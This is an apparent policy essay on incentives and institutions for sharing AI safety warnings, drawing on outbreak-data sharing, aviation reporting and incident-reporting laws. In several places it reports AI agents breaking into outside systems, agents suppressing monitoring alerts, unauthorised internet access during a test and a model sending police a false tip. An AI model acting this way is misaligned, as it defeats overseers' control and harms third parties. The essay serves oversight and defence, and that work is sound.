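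Embargoes should also end as early as possible. The Linux project does not extend them to fit conference dates, because developers have to keep updating unreleased patches. In 2008, attack code appeared within two days after details of a vulnerability leaked, and attackers with today's AI models probably need less time. The network should write the public warning on the first day of an embargo, so that it can publish within an hour of a leak.

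### Secrecy that protects the company

Rules that keep dangerous details from attackers can also hide failures from the public. SB 53 has already drawn this criticism. The final version lets companies redact trade secrets from safety reports and drops a duty to report code theft, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A company decides what counts as a trade secret, at least until someone challenges it, so it can easily use that label to hide an embarrassing failure.

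Setting an end date for confidentiality limits the damage secrecy can do. Three weeks after the Spectre news broke, some people at the developers' conference said they still weren't allowed to name the flaws. A network's contract should end confidentiality automatically, for example 90 days after a fix, unless the sender persuades the outside chair to extend it. Some methods, such as a jailbreak that helps with a pathogen, should stay secret for much longer. But the failure itself, and how long the company took to warn others, should still be disclosed on time.

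Published summaries let the public see patterns without the details. From 2027, California's emergency office will publish anonymised annual summaries of incident reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Readers may still guess which company a summary describes, and officials may make the summaries vague to prevent this. The outside chair's yearly counts would avoid this problem because they describe the whole network rather than one company.

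Outsiders also need a way to check that the summaries are true. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill introduced in the US House, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the causes of major cyber incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Nobody would face liability based on the board's findings, which should make companies more candid. But the board would investigate only when a majority of its members agreed, and it would not cover training mistakes that caused no cyber incident. The network's outside chair could cover such cases by picking confidential findings at random each quarter and checking whether the company had also told its regulator and anyone harmed.

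## Giving rivals a reason to share: lessons from outbreak data

Confidentiality rules make a warning less risky to send, but a company still needs a reason to send it. The recipient, usually a competitor, gets most of the benefit, while the sender admits a weakness and may give up a lead. Countries and laboratories face a similar problem when they find a new virus. A country that reports one may lose trade and tourists, and scientists who release its genetic sequence may see others publish the important papers or sell the vaccine. Since 2003, outbreak networks have tried several ways to make early sharing worthwhile, with very uneven results.

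### When reciprocity is enough

Suppose two rival developers each have a finding the other could use. A developer that shares its finding loses *c*, and its rival gains a larger amount, *b*. Game theorists call this the donation game, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes as the most basic model of reciprocity. If both share, each gains *b* − *c*. If neither does, both get nothing. If only one shares, it loses *c* and the other gains *b*. If they play only once, each does better by keeping quiet whatever the other does, so neither shares.

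Now suppose that after each round there is a chance *w* of another, and that each company stops sharing for good once the other has withheld something. The game lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average, so a company that always shares can expect (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. A company that withholds gets *b* once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good as withholding if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

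As an illustration, suppose *b* = 10. A company whose finding has *c* = 2 does at least as well by sharing as by withholding if the chance of another round is at least 0.2. For a company whose finding has *c* = 6, the threshold is 0.6. If the chance is 0.5, both companies expect 10 from withholding, but the first expects 16 from sharing and the second expects 8, so only the first shares.

Reciprocity therefore weakens when the sharer has more to lose, unless the receiver's benefit rises just as fast. It probably doesn't for a developer's own failures, which are embarrassing to admit and often only moderately useful to others. Reciprocity also weakens when competition seems likely to end soon. A developer that expects to pull far ahead within months, or to run out of money, has little use for its rivals' future warnings. If both companies know which round is the last, neither will share in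 it, so neither has a reason to share in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so neither company shares at all.

The thresholds also assume that each company notices immediately when the other withholds something. If it notices only with probability *q*, the condition becomes *w* ≥ *c*/(*c* + *q*(*b* − *c*)).

| Cost of sharing (benefit = 10) | Threshold if rivals always notice silence | Threshold if they notice one time in four |
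|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Poor detection makes even cheap findings harder to share. It is also realistic, because nobody outside a company knows what it has found.

Economists found similar problems in cybersecurity. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that share security information. Sharing let each firm reach the same level of security for less money, but each gained more by breaking the agreement and relying on the other's spending. The model left out an obvious reason for silence, that a firm may gain customers when a rival suffers a breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* adds that a firm may fear that sharing will hurt its sales or share price, and that no existing mechanism rewarded firms for sharing. Some members of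 sharing centres only receive information, as such models predict.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, concluded that sharing is worth more in more competitive industries, so rivalry doesn't always discourage it. In their model, customers buy more from firms whose security improves, and sharing also softens price competition. The increase in sales could help an AI network if business customers preferred developers that belonged to one, but softer price competition would raise antitrust concerns.

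*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) offers a partial remedy for poor detection. In its model of a whole group of firms that meet repeatedly, patient firms can keep sharing if a rating system gives even a rough signal of how honest each firm's reports are, or if members can tell one another whom they suspect of holding back. An AI network could produce such a signal by having its outside chair ask, whenever a member's failure became public, when the company first knew and whether it had told the desk.

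A group also gives each member more to lose. If each of six members sends one finding a round to the other five, a member gains 50 and gives up 6. The threat of expulsion then makes sharing worthwhile even if the chance of another round is only 0.12, provided that the others notice when a member withholds a finding. But expelling a developer from an AI network would leave that developer less able to prevent an accident that could harm everyone. A member that withholds findings should therefore lose its vote or its access to shared tools, but always continue to receive urgent warnings.

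The threat of retaliation also works badly when companies make mistakes. A developer may stay silent because its staff didn't recognise a finding, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026, and a rival that retaliates can start a long period in which neither shares. In a game with many rounds, a player can forgive a silent rival with a probability of up to 1 − *c*/*b* without inviting exploitation. That limit is 80% for the cheap finding and 40% for the costly one. Rivals are therefore likely to be least forgiving about the findings that matter most.

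Fear of a shared disaster could motivate rivals to share warnings where reciprocity fails. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology whose failure would end both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, holding back is an equilibrium and racing is not. When it is low, the firms race. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Their model concerns the pace of development, but the same motive applies to warnings. If a rival's accident would also hurt the sender, the benefit of preventing it offsets part of what the sender loses by sharing. If the sender recovers 3 of the 6 it loses, the threshold in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

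A developer that has fallen behind may not reason this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants were playing a simplified game that did not involve sharing warnings. Still, the result suggests that the members of a network that are behind may share the least, and their hurried work may produce the most failures.

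### SARS: eleven laboratories and one virus

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) emerged in southern China in late 2002. The World Health Organization (WHO) heard about it three months late. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* attributes the delay to a lack of investigators, laboratories and openness. By July 2003 the disease had killed 774 people.

In March 2003, soon after issuing a global alert, WHO set up a joint research project led by eleven laboratories in nine countries, according to *Molecular mechanisms of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)*. The scientists compared results in daily conference calls and posted images and test data on a private website. Laboratories in Hong Kong, Germany and the United States isolated a new coronavirus almost simultaneously (LeDuc and Barry, 2004, *SARS, the First Pandemic of the 21st Century*). In mid-April, about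 a month after the project began, WHO announced that this virus caused SARS.

The scientists would normally have raced one another to publish. They cooperated partly because health workers were dying and partly because they could do so without losing credit. Each of the three teams published its own paper, all within a few days in April. WHO ran the calls and was not competing for the discovery. The job was also narrow and short, so nobody had to settle who would own a vaccine.

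An AI network could organise the same kind of joint investigation when several developers see an attack that none of them understands. But the SARS laboratories had not caused the danger they were studying. A developer whose own agents were responsible for an attack would have far more to lose by sharing its findings on the daily call.

### Indonesia, bird flu and GISAID

Sharing broke down a few years later over who would benefit. For decades, national laboratories had sent influenza samples for free to a WHO network, which studied them and passed suitable strains to vaccine companies. By early 2007 Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from the H5N1 strain of bird flu than any other country. When it learned that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, it stopped sending samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that poor countries were giving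 away viruses and then couldn't afford the vaccines made from them.

Other governments complained that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians. They were right, but Indonesia had no other leverage. Negotiations lasted four years and produced the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's members adopted in May 2011. Vaccine makers that receive virus samples from the network now sign a contract and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of the vaccine they produce during a pandemic or reserving at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also together pay half its running costs each year.

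The framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic. Its contracts concern physical samples, so a company that works only from a genetic sequence can argue that it owes nothing. The most expensive promises made under the framework have not been tested, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011.

Scientists had a related complaint about credit. Publicly funded databases such as GenBank let anyone download a sequence anonymously, so if a laboratory uploaded its data early, another group could publish a paper on it first. In 2008 influenza researchers and officials launched GISAID, a database with stricter terms. Users must identify themselves, acknowledge the laboratories that collected and sequenced the virus, try to collaborate with them, and not share the data with unregistered people. Laboratories that had distrusted open databases accepted these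 terms and uploaded millions of sequences to GISAID during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The same terms gave the people who ran GISAID a lot of power. In March 2023 an international group of scientists analysed genetic data from the market in Wuhan where many early COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped. Chinese researchers had uploaded the data to GISAID. GISAID temporarily cut off the scientists' access, accusing them of breaking its rules by publishing before the people who had produced the data. The scientists said they had tried to collaborate. Researchers also complained that they couldn't find out who made GISAID's decisions or how to appeal against them. Credit rules brought in data that open databases would not have received, but one office should not write the rules, judge breaches and control access to data that people need in an emergency.

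### The genome of January 2020

On 3 January 2020, Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai received a sample from a Wuhan patient, and China's health commission told laboratories not to publish information about the disease without permission. The laboratory had the virus's genome within two days, and Zhang warned the authorities about what he had found. On 11 January he agreed by telephone to let his colleague Edward Holmes, at the University of Sydney, post the genome on a public website.

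Vaccine developers started work immediately. Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of their vaccine by 13 January. David Reddy, who heads the pharmaceutical industry's international federation, told NPR that early access "worked incredibly well", according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'* (2026). The federation's members profit from free access to sequences, but Moderna's timeline supports his claim.

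On 12 January, the day after the release, the authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification". In 2024 he slept outside another laboratory to protest against his team's eviction from it. The hospital that owned the building said it was closing the rooms for safety reasons and had offered him other space. Whatever the reasons for the closure and the eviction, other scientists in China could see what had happened to the person who first released the genome.

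The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that several Chinese government laboratories had decoded the coronavirus genome more than a week before its release. A scientist in Beijing had submitted a nearly complete sequence to GenBank on 28 December 2019. GenBank's staff replied that her submission lacked some technical information. She did not answer, and in January they removed it from the queue without publishing it. They were checking whether the file met the database's requirements and had no procedure for spotting an emergency. A network for sharing AI safety findings should have a person read every report on the day it arrives, even if the form is incomplete.

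### Omicron and the travel bans

In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa noticed a variant of the COVID-19 virus with an unusual number of mutations. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and held a press conference the next day. Within hours Britain announced that it would stop flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. The European Union and the United States soon followed. The American ban covered eight countries, six of which had not yet confirmed a case of the variant.

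The bans did little to keep out the variant, which WHO named Omicron. Dutch officials later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for having good laboratories. Scientists there also warned that cancelled flights were delaying deliveries of the chemicals they needed to keep sequencing the virus.

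The bans restricted travel from the countries that had looked for the variant, while it was already spreading in places that hadn't looked as hard. The governments that imposed them had an argument, since they didn't yet know how dangerous the variant was and a few days' delay might have helped hospitals prepare. But a health minister who watched this happen would have good reason to hesitate before announcing the next variant.

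### A 24-hour duty without a penalty

Countries had a legal duty to report long before Omicron. The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007 and binding on nearly every country, give a government 48 hours to assess a suspicious event. If the event may amount to an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. WHO can also ask a government to confirm unofficial reports, and the government has 24 hours to send a first reply.

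The record of compliance is poor in places, though delays also have innocent causes:

- **Mexico, 2009.** The government reported its swine flu outbreak in April, within weeks of the first known cases. Several countries then restricted flights from Mexico or imports of its pork.
- **Guinea, 2014.** WHO learned of the West African Ebola epidemic in March, about three months after the first death. Local doctors had not recognised the disease, so most of this was detection lag.
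- **China, 2020.** WHO learned of the Wuhan cases from public reports on 31 December 2019. It asked China to confirm them on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January.

The regulations also required governments to improve their ability to detect outbreaks by 2012, but only about a fifth said they had done so on time. Countries that restrict travel more than WHO advises are supposed to justify it to WHO within 48 hours, but many did not during the COVID-19 pandemic. An expert committee that reviewed the regulations in 2011 considered the lack of enforceable sanctions the regulations' most important structural weakness.

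Another gap in the 24-hour limit is that it starts only when the government has finished its assessment, so a slow or reluctant government can comply while telling nobody for days. An AI network's deadline should start at the first credible alarm. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after an alarm. A deadline that depended on their assessment would not have applied, but one that started with the alarm would have required at least a two-line note.

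The network should be able to question its members directly, as WHO can. When an outsider reports the name of an unfamiliar server, the desk could ask every member whether the server is theirs and expect an answer within 24 hours. A company can easily keep a finding to itself, but it would find it much harder to justify a false answer to a direct question. Its staff would also have to search their logs before answering.

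### A treaty waiting for its annex

COVID-19 led governments to try again. On 20 May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. They left the hardest part for an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing, which would set out how countries share dangerous pathogens and what they get in return. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that a ninth round of negotiations ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but no annex. Negotiators will hold three more sessions between January and March, and they aim to finish before the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Countries can't begin to ratify the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026).

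Wealthy countries have already agreed that 20% of the vaccines produced in a pandemic emergency would go to WHO, according to KBIA, but countries still disagree about how to guarantee this. Many lower-income countries want users to register and sign a contract before they can see pathogen data. Wealthy countries reply that this would slow research when speed matters most. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. Ramakrishnan, who writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, also saw signs of convergence.

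James Love, who runs the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, proposes leaving the data open and attaching the conditions to products. A company would have to sign a contract before selling a resulting vaccine in a given country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network objects that the countries that supplied the data will have lost their bargaining power by then. The United States, which has left WHO, is signing agreements with individual countries to exchange health aid for pathogen data. Suerie Moon, a global health scholar in Geneva, fears these deals will undermine the common system.

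An AI network can avoid much of this dispute by treating urgent warnings and valuable material differently. A warning that an agent is attacking a hospital should reach the hospital without conditions. A collection of jailbreaks or a working classifier can wait until the recipient signs a contract that specifies what the sender gets in return. The members should agree on those terms before the first exchange, because Indonesia's dispute took four years to settle and the annex has already taken eighteen months.

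### Credit the sender

Credit is easy to give for findings that reflect well on the sender. If a developer discovers poisoned text in a public dataset, recipients can name the developer's researchers whenever they use the finding, and the contract can let those researchers publish first once the embargo ends. Many AI researchers care about publishing as much as virologists do.

Public credit fails as an incentive when the company caused the danger. Nobody will congratulate a developer whose agent broke into a university, and being named would feel like a punishment. The network can still credit the developer for warning the university quickly. When a case becomes public, the outside chair could confirm how many hours passed between the first alarm and the message to the university, and the company could show that record to customers, insurers and regulators. The desk's log proves when the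 message arrived, but the time of the alarm would come from the company's own records, so the chair would need the right to inspect them.

### Share the benefits

Members that use a warning to build a filter, a test or a detection rule, the AI equivalents of a vaccine, should share that defence with whoever supplied the finding, including outsiders. A network could also promise that any victim that supplies evidence will get immediate access to the models that developers reserve for vetted defenders. Hugging Face lacked this access when it first analysed the July attack. Developers should pay for the desk, as vaccine makers help pay for the influenza network, so that universities and small companies can take part for free.

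If the sender caused the danger, the benefits should go first to the people harmed. The sender could lend them engineers or pay for the clean-up. It should still receive any fix that others develop, because an unrepaired system puts everyone at risk. It should not be paid for reporting, because a reward for admitting failures could weaken the incentive to prevent them.

### Do not punish the messenger

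South Africa reported a variant that it had not created, but an AI developer may be reporting its own negligence. A rule that protected the developer completely would let it escape responsibility by reporting. Virology faced this problem when scientists who needed to report SARS cases quickly were working for the institutions that had let the virus out. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* notes that 13 of the 17 cases confirmed after the epidemic ended were connected with laboratories. Six people caught the virus at work, and seven caught it through contact with an infected laboratory worker.

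The network should therefore protect members that send warnings, without changing who is responsible for the harm. Members could promise not to use a warning in advertising, sales pitches or lobbying against its sender. A member that blocks a rival's traffic after a warning, which is the closest equivalent of a travel ban, should have to give the desk its reasons within 48 hours and review the block after a week. People the agent harmed could still sue. Legal immunity for reports to the government needs separate treatment.

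A company should also lose more by staying silent than by warning others early, especially near the end of a race, when it no longer cares about future rounds. In the illustrative game, a company saves 6 by hiding a costly finding. If the others have a one-in-four chance of discovering this, a penalty of 24 would cancel the gain. If better checks raise the chance to three in four, a penalty of 8 would do so. A voluntary network can hardly impose such a penalty, since expulsion means little to a member that will soon stop needing the others. For the most serious failures, the penalty would have to come from a law that punishes late reporting.

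### Let trusted experts bypass slow approval

In January 2020 two scientists who trusted each other released the coronavirus genome before officials had approved it. Each AI company's releaser (the person named to approve outgoing warnings) and the releaser's deputy need to be able to act as quickly, without waiting for lawyers or managers. The contract should bar members from disciplining either of them for a warning sent in good faith, even if it turns out to be wrong. Otherwise they will remember that Zhang's laboratory was closed after the release, and wait for permission.

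They should have less freedom than Zhang had, though. A virus genome helps many more people make tests and vaccines than do harm, so publishing it was reasonable. A working jailbreak is more useful for doing harm than for preventing it, so their standing permission should cover only warnings that omit the method.

When the company caused the danger, its experts may be the people who made the mistake. Even honest staff who ran a faulty test can be the slowest to accept that it was faulty. At least one person with the right to bypass approval should therefore work outside the teams that train and test models, have access to the monitoring logs, and be able to act on an alarm even after the on-call team has dismissed it.

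## Connecting government without silencing the companies

Unlike company networks, governments can warn thousands of hospitals or banks at once, draw on intelligence about hostile states, arrest a thief and order a company to stop. These powers also make companies cautious. An engineer who tells an official about an escaped agent may be supplying evidence against their own employer, so the company's lawyers will want to delay the call or limit what is said. But if officials promised never to punish anyone, a company could escape responsibility for negligence by admitting it. Aviation has spent fifty years working on how to encourage reports without excusing negligence.

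### Why pilots confess to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots, responded in 1975 with a scheme for reporting mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which understood aviation and had no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and works like this:

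1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what went wrong. Their name and phone number go on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report within a few working days and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no record of the name.
4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without identifying the reporter.
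5. NASA publishes many of the reports, with identifying details removed, in a database that anyone can search.

An FAA rule forbids the agency to use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the mistake was inadvertent, the FAA has not found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years, and the pilot can prove with the stamped strip that they reported the mistake within ten days.

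The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports in a normal year and has received more than two million in total. These counts can't measure how often a mistake happens, because reporting is voluntary and some people report mainly for the protection. NASA also can't make anyone act on a report. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that voluntary reports and flight data had for years recorded dangerously close encounters between helicopters and airliners there.

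NASA's system protects individuals, whereas an AI report will usually come from a company. The FAA has a separate programme for airlines. An airline normally avoids a fine if it discloses its own violation before the FAA discovers it, stops the violation immediately and agrees on a permanent fix. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying them for days with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million. An AI version of this programme would need someone other than the official who usually supervises the company to check that the dangerous activity had stopped.

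NASA can also keep a pilot who files a safety report anonymous, because there are hundreds of thousands of other pilots. There are too few frontier AI developers for anonymity to protect them, so an AI scheme would have to rely on limits on how officials may use the reports.

### Deadlines in California, New York and the European Union

California and the European Union already require developers to report some incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. The state rules in this table come from California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), Counsel Stack, IRMI and Davis Polk.

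| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if they develop, deploy or operate such models in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
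| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Who else may see it | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies, including the attorney general | Authorities bound by confidentiality rules |
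| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York and California both exempt the reports from public-records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), even the copies California legislators receive may leave out what a company calls a trade secret.

California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

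- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that causes death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the laws reserve for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

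A developer whose frontier model weights were stolen would therefore have no duty to report the theft to either state unless someone got hurt. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could cover it, and OpenAI could argue that its agents were breaking into systems rather than deceiving their developer. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. That fits the fourth category better, though a lawyer could still dispute how much it increased catastrophic risk.

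The European definition of a "serious incident" is broader. A single death is enough, as is serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act's general duty still applies to it. It's unclear how far these rules cover internal tests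 of unreleased models, where the worst incidents of 2026 began.

New York's deadline is closer than California's to what a network needs for a first alarm, because it starts when the company has good reason to believe that an incident has happened, while California's starts only at discovery. If either law covered an event like the Medicare case, notice as late as the Australian government received would miss New York's deadline, and probably California's.

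No federal reporting standard existed when New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in March 2026, as Davis Polk noted. Both states may accept an equivalent federal rule in place of their own. Since then, a task force created by President Trump has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), which cites Axios. The legal force of that order is unclear. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the Frontier Act to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws, according to Lau and colleagues.

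These laws mostly deal with disasters that have already happened, so a developer that reports only when legally required will stay silent about the near misses that would help others most. It is also unclear what happens after a company reports. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* makes this point about California, and adds that outside evaluators who report a danger themselves have no protection from retaliation. The first evidence of what happens to reports should come from California's emergency office, whose first summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

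### Offices that companies can call voluntarily

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute are the easiest government bodies for a developer to talk to, because they test models and don't regulate. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could together have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

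CAISI also leads a task force on national-security testing. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Energy Department's laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A developer worried that its model can help someone build a nuclear weapon can therefore reach people with the right clearances through one office. But neither institute can promise that a court or an investigator will never see what a company sends it.

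For cyberattacks, the main US contact is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In January 2025 CISA published an AI playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and foreign governments. Taking part is voluntary. The playbook has checklists for reporting an incident or a vulnerability and explains what the agency does with a report. Staff first check it and compare it with what they already know. They can then warn likely victims, coordinate a repair with the software's maker, help to disrupt the attacker or publish an advisory. Senders can mark how widely the agency may share the information. The playbook is much better suited to reporting a stolen model or an agent attacking a server than a model that deceives its own developer. The agency also lost about a third of its staff in 2025, so a company should check that its contacts still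 work there.

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, opened on 14 July 2026 under an executive order Trump signed six weeks earlier. The Treasury manages it with the cybersecurity agency and the Defense Department. AI developers, banks and utilities can submit flaws. Engineers from government and industry confirm them, remove duplicates, decide which are most urgent and help to fix them. An official said in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) that one aim was to stop organisations from duplicating work on the same flaws. The White House did not name the companies taking part.

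Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank's reports could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. The main protection is the 2015 Cybersecurity Act, which Congress keeps renewing for short periods. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests that the terms of participation could provide some protection if the Act lapses. It also notes that Gold Eagle is not for reporting attacks in progress.

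ANCHOR-CI is a set of councils in which government and industry discuss threats to critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security created it in 2026, fifteen months after closing its predecessor, CIPAC. CIPAC gave participants legal protection when they discussed incidents in a group, but the new charter omits this, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, the health sector centre's security chief, said companies had relied on this protection to speak candidly. ANCHOR-CI can still be useful for warning hospitals and power companies about a general danger, but a developer shouldn't describe its own failure there.

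The House's AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, formed in November 2026, has more than two dozen members from both parties. Lau and colleagues report that it also plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, using its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to work out the causes and inform Congress's response. But as an informal group, it can't demand documents, enforce secrecy or stop an attack. The network should keep the caucus off the emergency list and send it a short account once the danger has passed.

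### Warnings that cross borders

An AI agent can attack a computer abroad as easily as one nearby. The closest thing to an international contact list is the network of national AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They have mainly compared methods and run joint tests. The network was not designed to raise alarms, but it could become more useful in emergencies if each member named one official who answers at any hour and knows whom to call in their own government.

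China is not a member. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November. Little is public about who would answer a call, what counts as an incident or whether either side has used the channel.

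Official hotlines may go unanswered in a crisis. In February 2023, China refused a call from the US defence secretary after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. The line between Washington and Moscow, opened in 1963, has been more dependable, partly because operators on both sides send test messages every hour. The AI channel needs similar tests, and it needs rules that let an official confirm that an agent belongs to their side without admitting to a deliberate attack. Until those exist, a US developer whose agent is attacking a Chinese hospital should warn the hospital directly as well as telling its own government.

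### When one agency receives warnings and investigates

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It has not accused either company of breaking the law.

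The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the task force that ordered companies to report incidents immediately. Infobae reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had been late with some of these notices. An engineer deciding whether to call the task force has to consider that one of its leaders is already investigating the company. Ferguson has also said publicly that the logs showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. He may be right, but companies will be less willing to share early, uncertain evidence with someone who has already taken a position on the cause.

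California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a similar double role. He enforces SB 53, which lets his office share incident reports with other parts of government. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), his lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack cites the company's own statement that agents could disable monitoring and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company lawyer who reads the complaint could reasonably advise publishing less.

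So far the investigations do not seem to have silenced the companies completely. OpenAI published both of those findings after the FTC had confirmed its inquiry. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July. But nobody outside the companies can count the cases that did not become public. Investigations also have advantages, because they can force a company to hand over records it would never volunteer, and a developer that expects an investigation has a reason to prevent the next incident.

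The inquiry has also reached METR, the evaluator that helped analyse the Hugging Face attack, according to the headline of Capelouto and Gold (2026), *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. This may simply be because METR holds useful evidence, but it still gives evaluators a reason to write down less.

Aviation addresses this problem by treating accidents and near misses differently. Its reporting system protects pilots who admit a near miss, while investigators remain free to pursue accidents. For AI, an agent that enters someone else's system would count as an accident, and an agent that reaches the internet during a test but harms nothing would be a near miss. Under this rule, Bonta could still sue over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have told a neutral office about the forbidden internet access its staff noticed in May without the report becoming evidence against the company.

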